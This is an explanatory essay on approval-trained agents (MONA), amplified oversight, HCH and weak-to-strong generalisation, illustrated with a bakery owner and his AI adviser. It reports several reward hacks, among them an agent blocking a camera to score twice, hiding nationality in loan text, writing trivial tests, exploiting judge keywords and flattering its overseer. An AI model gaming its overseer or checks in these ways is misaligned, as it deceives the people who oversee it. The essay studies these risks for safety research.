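# Task decomposition and the ceiling on approval-trained agents

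## Approval training and overseers with helpers

Training a machine-learning agent requires a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. In chess the rules supply one, but most work that people would like to give to a machine has no such rules. The trainer then has roughly two options, which are to judge an action by its results or to have a competent judge rate it before anyone carries it out. Approval training uses the second. The agent learns to choose the action that its judge, called the overseer, rates highest in advance, and it receives no reward for how things turn out. The overseer can be a person, a committee or another piece of software. Some AI safety researchers like this approach because it removes the reward for a whole class of cheating. The worry is that an agent that learns only what its overseer can see to be good may never become much better than its overseer.

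Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in 2014 using two characters, a human named Hugh and a software agent named Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose Hugh owns a bakery and wants to open a second shop. Arthur could draft a thousand different business plans, and it submits the one it expects Hugh would rate highest after a quiet weekend reading it. Whether the shop would make money affects Arthur's choice only through Hugh's opinion on that question. Hugh doesn't have to read all thousand plans. He can rate a sample, and a model trained on his ratings can predict the rest.

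Hugh's ratings of Arthur's actions have to reflect the stakes. Christiano gives the example of a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action. Arthur will be as cautious as Hugh wants only if Hugh rates a fatal crossing far below an unnecessary detour.

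### Reward for outcomes, reward for approval

The usual alternative is outcome feedback, where the agent's reward depends on what actually happened. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wrote the two kinds of training as a pair of formulas. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action in each situation, such that at every step $i$

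$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r$ is the reward for an action, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways events might go. The agent maximises the reward it gets now plus the reward it can expect later. If Arthur's reward is the bakery's monthly profit, then training credits a decision in January with the profit it helps to bring in by December.

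MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It deletes the sum over later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for what follows. Training is short-sighted because nothing that happens after the step can change the agent's reward for it, but the overseer looks as far ahead as he can. In Christiano's example, Hugh's rating is Arthur's only reward. Farquhar and colleagues allow that in practice a trainer may collect a single rating that covers both terms.

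The change makes the agent's planning depend on the overseer's foresight, his ability to predict how a decision will help later. Under the first formula, trial and error can turn up a January decision that helps in December for reasons nobody understands, and training will reinforce it. Under the second, training reinforces a January decision for its December benefit only if the overseer could see in January why it would help.

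### What approval training prevents

Giving up the later rewards can be worthwhile because an agent may earn them through "reward hacking", the standard name for behaviour that scores well but that the designer would not want if he understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-action hacks from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone.

In a version of the bakery example with several steps, suppose Arthur's reward is the profit in Hugh's monthly report. In January, Arthur recommends a shorter report that omits the page on unpaid bills. From February, it sells bread on credit to any café that asks. Reported profit rises all year, while the cafés run up large debts to Hugh that they will never pay. With outcome feedback, the later rewards strengthen the January recommendation. With approval training, the recommendation earns only what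 Hugh thinks a shorter report is worth, which is little. Arthur therefore has nothing to gain in January from a benefit that Hugh does not foresee, even though Hugh has detected nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An agent under the ordinary formula can gain by controlling every later situation and reward. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it can gain only by influencing the present situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's present rating. The proof is short because later rewards no longer appear in what the agent maximises.

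One experiment compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on a task where a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader scored the test cases for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivially easy test cases, then code that passed them but did badly on a held-out set of proper tests. MONA, with the same rewards at each step, scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the held-out tests. The setting was contrived, since the researchers had to instruct the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. But the two runs differed only in whether training optimized each step for later rewards as well as its own.

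A second test used a small grid on which the agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode once it detects a box going in. An agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for a neural-network agent in this environment. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. Under MONA, it never did so and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

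Those figures come from an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath replaced that overseer with learned classifiers that predict whether an action leads to intended or hacked behaviour, the camera trick still did not appear, but the best run produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the most likely explanation is that the agent had hardly learned anything yet.

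The protection depends on the overseer judging an action before its outcome is known. In a third test, an agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, so leaking it raised the agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing the "approval" by having a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring its decision. The hack returned, with nationality hidden in how favourable the rewritten text sounded, because a rating that contains the outcome brings back the incentives of outcome feedback.

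Approval training leaves some problems unsolved. Arthur can still flatter Hugh, or write a plan that merely sounds good, because both tricks work within one step. An agent may also have bad habits from other parts of its training. Another drawback is that if Hugh cannot see the point of a brilliant plan, it gets no more approval than a foolish one. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed the benefits for the systems of the day, because people could still catch and patch their hacks. They proposed the method for much more capable future systems.

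### Twenty assistants

If the overseer supplies the foresight, a better overseer should make a better agent. The grid experiment supports this on a small scale. The short-sighted agent behaved as intended less reliably as the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts. This raises the question of how Hugh could become a better judge without becoming a different person.

Hugh could get help, but his helpers have to share his goals as well as work on the same question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer might commission a research team or open a prediction market before giving a rating. They warn that in the loan example, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict that the agent will score well, and push the rating up without telling anyone why.

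The most important help here comes from the agent itself. For example, Hugh might have to rate a forty-page plan for the second shop with the help of twenty assistants, each a copy of Arthur. He could ask one whether the rent is normal for the street, another whether the cash-flow table adds up, and a third how long the council takes to license a bakery. He then considers their answers and rates the plan. Hugh and his assistants together form an amplified overseer.

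Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A human breaks a question into subquestions one at a time, copies of the current model answer them, and the human uses their answers to compose a final one. The model then learns from this combined system instead of from the human alone. At first the model's answers are noise that the human might as well ignore, so in effect it learns from the human. Once it can handle simple questions, the human with twenty copies of it can handle slightly harder ones, and the model learns from those. The model continues to have something better to learn from for as long as a human coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone.

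*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses $M$ for the model and $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers questions with access to $M$. The model can learn from $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ in two ways. It can imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, learning to give the same answers. It can also propose its own answers for $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ to rate, and training then pushes it towards higher ratings. Hubinger calls the second method "approval-based amplification", and it is approval training with an amplified overseer. In both methods, the step from the slow $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ to a single fast model is called distillation.

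Christiano and colleagues tested only imitation, with a hand-written program in place of the human. It worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, but they say the result does not show whether people can split up real tasks. They also note that the finished model need not work the way the group did. Splitting a problem into subquestions generates a training signal, and the model may learn to solve the problem as a whole. So Arthur does not have to think in twenty pieces when it writes a business plan, though the overseer who rates the plan may have to.

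### The idealised limit

Each assistant could have assistants too. With twenty per person, Hugh's question reaches 400 helpers at the second level and 8,000 at the third. This forms a decomposition tree, in which a question splits into subquestions, these split again until each is small enough to answer in a short time, and the answers pass back up. Each short piece of work in the tree is called a node. The person or model working on a node sees only its subquestion and the answers from the nodes below it.

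Christiano calls the unlimited version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

Readers of the post asked how the recursion ever stops. It stops if each Hugh answers what he can and splits up only what he can't, so that the questions keep getting smaller. If every Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the recursion never stops and nobody does any work. If the questions go in circles, more than one machine fits the definition, and paulfchristiano agreed that someone would need a separate argument to rule out the bad ones.

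HCH is what imitation would reach with unlimited data and training. Hubinger points out that approval-based amplification in general has a different limit. That limit is a tree in which humans alternate with models, where each model seeks the approval of the human below it, and that human consults an older model. The tree might do better than HCH, since a model could find an idea that no human in the tree would have had. It might also fill with bad ideas that please the humans rating them. Having the human rate an answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it recovers HCH, but approval training then becomes a form of imitation.

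DeepMind's researchers call the general aim amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as a human could give if he understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes it more loosely as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts. Both definitions describe a standard that the rating should meet, but a rating made with the help of twenty assistants, or 8,000, may still fall short of it.

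Shah and colleagues give an encouraging but limited example. No lawyer can check a contract of several thousand pages in reasonable time, but a second AI can point to a few suspect lines, which a human can quickly judge. This works partly because the flaw is confined to a few lines. In a post about amplification, OpenAI states the underlying assumption that a person who cannot judge a whole task can still, given a piece of it, identify the smaller pieces that make it up. The post's example is defending a computer network, which splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the two taken together, but someone has to know to include that third piece.

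Suppose that Arthur's plan has Hugh buy an oven twice the size the shops need and sign a contract to supply a hospital at a price barely above cost. The assistant with the oven page reports that the oven will stand idle half the day. The assistant with the contract page reports that the present oven is too small to fill the order, and that the margin would be poor anyway. Both are right about their own page, but the hospital wants its bread baked at night, when the big oven would otherwise be idle, so the oven and the contract make good business together. Does Hugh's judgment, with or without help, limit how good Arthur can become? And can assistants who each see one piece recognise a plan that is good only as a whole?

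## Why approval caps what the agent learns

Christiano thought that Hugh's judgment limits Arthur. He wrote that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. If Arthur is less able, it either never thinks of the best action or fails to predict that Hugh would like it. If Hugh is less able, Arthur may think of the best action but reject it because it correctly predicts a low rating.

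His example was chess. An agent that plays to win should make good moves whatever Hugh thinks of them, while an approval-trained Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good. Suppose Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that forces mate in twelve moves. Hugh can look only three moves ahead, so he sees a lost queen and rates the move near zero, and Arthur plays something safer.

### Three plans for the bakery

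Suppose Arthur has thought of three plans for Hugh's business. Plan P is a small second shop a few streets away, which would earn £5,000 a month. Plan Q is the big oven together with the hospital contract, which would earn £9,000. Plan R is a café in the railway station. It would be full all day, but the rent would swallow most of the takings and leave £2,000. Hugh rates each plan by forecasting its monthly profit, and Arthur, which predicts his forecasts perfectly, submits the plan with the highest one. In thousands of pounds:

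| Overseer | Forecast for P | Forecast for Q | Forecast for R | Arthur submits | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh alone | 5 | 3 | 6 | R | 2 |
| Hugh, after someone checks the station rent | 5 | 3 | 2 | P | 5 |
| Hugh, once he also sees why the oven and the contract belong together | 5 | 9 | 2 | Q | 9 |

Checking the rent more than doubles Hugh's profit. But he could keep checking the station café for a year and never earn more than £5,000, because his remaining mistake is about Q. Any forecast for Q above 5, even an inexact one, would be enough for Arthur to submit it.

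The same reasoning works for any set of plans. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of a plan $a$ and $H(a)$ Hugh's rating of it. Let $a^*$ be the best plan Arthur can think of, and $\hat a$ the plan with the highest rating, which Arthur submits. The value that Hugh loses is

$$V(a^*)-V(\hat a)=\big[V(a^*)-H(a^*)\big]+\big[H(a^*)-H(\hat a)\big]+\big[H(\hat a)-V(\hat a)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no plan has a higher rating than $\hat a$. So the loss is at most the amount by which Hugh underrates the best plan plus the amount by which he overrates the plan he gets. When Hugh judges alone, the brackets are 6, −3 and 4, and he loses 7. After the rent check, they are 6, −2 and 0, and he loses 4. The best available plan, $a^*$, depends on which plans Arthur thinks of. If it had never thought of the hospital, $a^*$ would be P.

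Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh ranks the plans. If Hugh overestimated every plan by £3,000, Arthur would submit the same one. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a related result for language-model agents that receive a score for each step towards a final outcome. Maximising the step scores guarantees the best outcome only if the way they order the available actions meets a certain condition. An agent that maximises the scores does worse than it could if they strictly reverse the true order, and it may pick the worse of two actions if both score the same.

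### A ceiling is not a floor

Hugh alone ended up with £2,000 a month, although he had judged the £5,000 plan correctly. He would have done better with a less inventive Arthur that had thought only of P, because the highest-rated plan on a longer list is more likely to be one whose rating is too high. So the weaker of the two abilities sets an upper limit on what Hugh gets, but he can get much less.

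Christiano expected approval training to fail gently. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh had expected, the only problem would be some wasted intelligence. This applies when Hugh underrates Q, but not when he overrates R. Christiano acknowledged that an agent that maximises approval might seek out actions Hugh rates highly because he does not understand them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a more extreme result from an older experiment with Atari games. Researchers trained a model of human preferences for a game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent to score well on it. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its actual score in the game plummeted. That agent planned over many steps, so it was not under approval training, but it had the same incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. The usual remedy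 is to keep people giving feedback during training, so that they can correct a mistake once the agent starts to exploit it. In Hugh's case, this works only if he thinks less of the station café after reading about it many times.

### Producing a plan and recognising one

Hugh's ability to recognise a good plan sets the ceiling, and it may be far greater than his ability to think of one. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. In their example from computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. They allow for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but argue that a person can then ask for an explanation, which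 is usually easier to check than to write.

Suppose that one in a hundred of Arthur's plans is good, and that Hugh's own plans are no better. At one plan a month, Hugh would need more than eight years on average to write a good one. Arthur drafts 500 overnight, and the chance that at least one is good is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. If Hugh always recognises a good plan when he reads it, he will almost certainly find one that would probably have taken him years to write. Training Arthur on Hugh's choices then raises the share of good plans in the next batch.

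Suppose instead that Hugh recognises every good plan but also accepts 1% of the bad ones by mistake. Of 500 plans, about 5 are good and 495 are bad. He accepts the 5 good plans and about 5 bad ones, so roughly half of what he accepts is bad, even though he is right about 99% of the bad plans he reads. In general, if a fraction $g$ of the drafts is good and Hugh wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the bad ones, the good share of the plans he accepts is

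$$\frac{g}{g+f(1-g)}$$

The number of drafts does not appear in the formula. With 5,000 plans, Hugh would accept about 50 good ones and 50 bad ones. But the rarer good plans are, the fewer mistakes Hugh can make before most of the plans he accepts are bad. If only one plan in 10,000 is good and he still makes the same 1% of mistakes, about 99% of the plans he accepts are bad.

The real proportion may be worse, because a trained agent does not draw its plans at random. A bad plan that fools Hugh earns as much approval as a good one, and if such plans are easier to write, Arthur will tend to learn to write them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case in which the judge was a language model. An automatic optimiser raised an agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the improvement was spurious. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, so imitating the expected phrasing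 was an easier way to score than answering precisely. The optimiser found this weakness without any hint of it in its history. The researchers then refined the judge's prompt, which had no effect or made the judge slightly worse.

### Judging before the result is known

Someone checking a round trip has all the information he needs on the page, but the quality of a business plan depends mostly on things that have not happened yet. Leike and colleagues made their assumption about judging results, and a customer can judge a loaf without being able to bake. Under approval training, Hugh has to judge an action before seeing its results, which is like judging the loaf from its recipe. Judging a recipe is still easier than inventing one, but the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one is smaller than the round-trip example suggests.

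Leike and colleagues saw the same difficulty in what they called myopic reinforcement learning, which works much like approval training. They granted that a person who can't do a backflip could teach an agent to do one this way, but the person has to know which movements several steps before the landing deserve a reward. This is the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the problem to the training algorithm. They wrote that giving it to the user limits the agent's "potential for ingenuity" and makes the user responsible for avoiding bad consequences later on. They expected that such feedback would not typically produce strongly superhuman performance.

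The limit applies to ordinary work too. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports an attempt to train an agent to run a business by first teaching it one skill, reordering onions before they ran out. The training scored each morning's order by comparing its estimated margin with that of a fixed buying rule. The scores rose reliably, but the value of the business over the full 90 days fell. The scoring favoured aggressive orders of a single item, and the storage dock turned deliveries away. In early prototypes, as many as 306 cases were refused in a quarter.

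The researchers fixed this by grading the agent on the whole quarter, so that refused deliveries and written-off stock counted against it. The judge here was a formula that ignored the dock. A person who knew the business might have thought of the dock and rated the big orders lower. But outcome feedback counts these losses even if nobody thinks of the dock, while approval training counts them only if the judge does.

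### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Leike and colleagues cited the move as the kind of creative solution people should want from machine learning.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with their method would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts. If a Go master had rated AlphaGo's moves in advance, he would have marked this one down, and training would have steered the program away from it. Faster or more careful rating would not raise this ceiling, because even the best human judges thought the right move was wrong.

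How much this concession matters depends on the task. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Hugh's reported profit is a much less reliable guide. If Arthur does something baffling and profits rise, it may have found a strategy that no baker ever thought of, or a new way to run up bad debts. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot in general be relied on to tell these cases apart, or even to notice that there is a difference. Approval training rules out both, which is a large sacrifice in Go but may be a reasonable one in a bakery.

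The experts eventually understood the move, which suggests that it was beyond their foresight rather than beyond human understanding, and an overseer can get help with foresight. Their later judgment doesn't prove that more time alone would have been enough to understand the move, because by then they had seen the rest of the game.

### Six ways to construct a rating

The ceiling therefore depends on what goes into the rating. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct one, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

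| How Hugh arrives at the rating | Where the ceiling lies |
|---|---|
| He asks, "Would this help me finish the task?" and predicts how he would complete it himself | At or somewhat above Hugh's own way of doing the job |
| He predicts how useful the action will be if Arthur carries on from there | At the limit of what Hugh can see the point of, including plans he could not carry out |
| He relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | At the limit of what the forecaster can foresee |
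| He completes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | At what works in Hugh's hands, whether or not he knows why |
| He has Arthur complete the task in a simulator and uses the result | At Arthur's own ability, as far as the simulator is accurate |
| He lets the task run its course in reality and does the same sums as ordinary reinforcement learning | At Arthur's own ability |

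Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to locate the lowest of these ceilings. Let $\pi$ be Hugh's own way of running the bakery, and let $v_\pi(s)$ be the total reward he can expect if he follows it from situation $s$ onwards. Suppose he predicts this number correctly and uses it as his approval:

$$r^A(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s_{i+1})\big]$$

Arthur then picks the action that would be best if Hugh took over immediately afterwards. Hugh's own choice is among the options, so Arthur's is at least as good. Repeating this at every step gives an agent whose expected reward is at least as high as Hugh's in every situation, whereas perfect imitation would only match Hugh's.

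They also show that if $\pi$ is the best possible way to run the bakery, Arthur's behaviour becomes the best possible too. Looking only one step ahead therefore doesn't make his behaviour worse when the forecasts are perfect, and any ceiling comes from the forecasts. Both theorems assume that Hugh predicts correctly and that training finds the best action every time, so they don't apply if Hugh wrongly expects £6,000 from the station café.

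Rating actions by whether Hugh could finish the task himself is too strict for most purposes, because he would have to reject any plan that only Arthur could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be right to predict how useful an action will be if Arthur continues the task. Their two experiments with language models used this kind of rating. Arthur could also explain its plan before Hugh rates it, which might be enough for Hugh to see the point of the hospital contract. But an explanation also gives Arthur another way to talk him into a bad plan.

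Better forecasting raises the ceiling, even with no added information about results. For example, if Hugh were overseeing a Go program and could consult an adviser who understood Move 37 in advance, he could approve the move.

Once a rating includes a result, Arthur can earn approval for something that nobody foresaw. Suppose Arthur suggests putting the bread counter on the left, and Hugh runs the shop that way in a good simulator. If sales go up, the suggestion earns a high rating even if Hugh doesn't know why it worked. The same method will reward a hack that Hugh completes without noticing, and it gives Arthur a reason to nudge him into completing one. This happened in the loan experiment, where a frozen model completed the hack.

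If Arthur completes the task itself, its incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the only remaining protection is that Arthur gains nothing from exploiting real-world features that the simulator lacks. Running the task in reality removes that protection too. Each of these changes allows both good plans and reward hacks that Hugh could not have foreseen.

### What the camera experiment measured

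Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of foresight directly in the grid with the camera. They calculated how much each situation was worth to an agent that behaves as intended, pushing in one box and stopping. They used these values as perfect approval, and added random noise to them to simulate an overseer with worse foresight. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training counts actual rewards. A horizon of one step gives the MONA agent, and a horizon of 50 steps, the maximum length of an episode, gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

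With perfect approval, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera and score twice. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it perform strongly without blocking the camera. At that horizon, actual rewards made up for some of the foresight the overseer lacked, but the agent still didn't look far enough ahead to benefit from the hack.

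The horizon can safely be longer when the hack is more complicated. In a modified grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and when it needed more boxes, it learned to block it only at longer horizons. In practice, a trainer would not know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious guess.

A longer horizon does not always improve performance. In a short decision problem built as a counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. Poor approval can also be worse than none. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the camera trick better than an agent with very noisy approval did.

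These results are only weak evidence about a ceiling. The approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, so the agent could not have found a better strategy that the overseer had missed. The noise was also random, and random errors can partly cancel out when an agent learns from many ratings. Hugh makes the same mistake about the hospital contract every time, so more ratings from him would not cancel it out.

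Heath's classifiers are closer to a real overseer, since they had to learn from examples to predict where an action would lead. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

After so little training, this agent had probably not reached the limit of what its overseer could teach it, so the gap between its 11.9% of intended behaviour and the 99.9% under perfect approval may not measure the ceiling. Heath also raises the possibility that the classifiers' signal was too weak to train any coherent behaviour, in which case the ceiling would be low. Runs this short cannot separate the two explanations, and Heath ran most configurations only once. The absence of hacking is also hard to interpret, because an agent that fails at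 everything has no opportunity to hack. Finding the ceiling would require training an agent on the same classifiers for something like a million steps and seeing where its performance levels off.

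## How an agent can still do better than its overseer

An approval-trained agent can be more capable than its overseer, although people sometimes state the ceiling in a way that rules this out. A language model has usually learned to predict an enormous amount of text before anyone rates its plans, so Arthur may well know more than Hugh about hospital kitchens, tax law and Portuguese. Hugh's ratings need not erase that knowledge.

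### Abilities held and abilities used

Christiano himself expected only that some of a smarter Arthur's intelligence would be wasted. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. An agent may be able to understand such strategies, but it has no reason to learn to use them because they earn no extra approval and probably take some effort to carry out.

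Suppose Arthur has learned from its reading that hospitals want their bread baked at night. It can then work out that Plan Q, the big oven with the hospital contract, is the best plan, but it submits another because it predicts that Hugh will give Q a low forecast. Approval training didn't give Arthur the ability to see what is good about Q. If Arthur had started as a blank network with only Hugh's ratings to learn from, it would probably never have found out about night baking, because none of his ratings depended on it.

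An ability Arthur doesn't use now may still appear if someone later gives it a different reward or different instructions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged. Arthur can also use its spare intelligence to predict Hugh's reactions, and predicting how a tired baker will react to a forty-page plan may take more skill than writing a good plan.

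Arthur might choose plans better than Hugh does by averaging out Hugh's mistakes, generalising beyond his ratings, or doing what he approves of faster and more reliably. Plan Q is a useful test for all of these because Hugh wrongly rates it low.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose Hugh and two friends each judge which of two plans is better. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. This rises to 84% with five judges and 98% with 25 judges.

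Arthur can get the same benefit from Hugh alone if Hugh's mistakes vary from day to day. A model trained on thousands of Hugh's comparisons learns that he prefers one kind of plan to another about 70% of the time. Arthur then picks that kind every time, as Hugh would if he could rate every plan many times and average his ratings.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for this effect in chess. They trained models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a cut-off and without giving the models the rules or a view of the board. They then set the "temperature" very low, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely output. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

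If 40% of weak players find the good move in a position and the rest are spread across a dozen blunders, the good move is still the most common one, so a model that always plays the most common move will find it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model that exactly reproduces an even mixture of its teachers, without lowering the temperature, cannot beat the best of them. An approval-trained agent doesn't need a lower temperature, because it already takes the action with the highest expected rating.

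The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but a 1500 player is not a noisy version of a 2000 player. The moves were also less varied in the data that included the stronger players. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model's ability to remove human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

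Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a larger gain using invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing completed more than 80% of the test sentences correctly. There were many possible wrong answers, and the experts' mistakes were spread across them, so the right answer was usually the most common. With only two possible answers, a majority vote among these experts would have been right even less often than a single expert.

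Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often make the same mistakes. Suppose all the raters make the same mistake on 20% of questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many raters Hugh adds. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if the experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. Hugh could apply this by having his accountant rate the contracts.

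Optimisation makes the mistakes that raters share more important. If each rater wrongly accepts 30% of bad plans, independently of the others, one rater accepts about 300 out of 1,000 bad plans, and a majority of 25 raters accepts about 17. But if another 50 plans contain a trick that fools every rater, the majority accepts all 50, and Arthur will learn to write more of them. Averaging would help Q only if Hugh and his friends underrated it only occasionally.

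### Generalising beyond the ratings

Arthur has to guess how Hugh would rate plans that Hugh has never read, and his guess may be better than Hugh's own rating would have been. Suppose Hugh has rated a thousand ordinary plans roughly in line with their profits. The simplest rule that fits his ratings might be that he likes plans that make money, and that rule would give Q a high rating. Abreu and colleagues describe another possibility, that a model might combine facts that no single teacher knows. It could learn from one baker that hospitals take bread at dawn and from another that big ovens stand idle at night.

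Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a model can learn more than its teacher knows. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same measure of success, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

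$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. In chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. The student recovered only about 10% on the task closest to approval training, which was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

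According to Burns and colleagues, the teacher only has to draw out what the student already knows, rather than teach it new skills. The labels indicate what the task is, and a capable student may find it easier to do the task than to copy the teacher's particular mistakes. In their experiments, larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

But training the student only to fit the teacher's labels eventually erodes its advantage over the teacher. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student would learn to imitate the teacher perfectly, and PGR would be zero. In their experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall before it had finished one pass through the data.

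Whether a student can do better than its teacher depends largely on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is a theoretical study of a favourable case, in which the weak teacher can only guess at random on the hardest examples, while the stronger student can represent a rule that gets every example right. Random guesses contain no false pattern for the student to learn, but it could learn one from Hugh's opinion of hospital contracts.

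*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student are closer in size, but also when the student is larger. If Arthur grows and Hugh stays the same, the first effect reduces the improvement and the second increases it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an image-recognition student that learned from images unlike those its teacher had trained on, and did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. An agent that optimises hard for approval may create the same problem by writing plans unlike any that Hugh has learned to judge.

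### A recovery of 97%

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much higher PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked as automated researchers, inventing and testing ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. The strong model's task was again to predict which chat answer people prefer. Both models were open, and the weak one had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

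The student closed 97% of the performance gap between its teacher and a copy of itself trained on correct labels, but this doesn't necessarily mean that 97% of its answers were correct.

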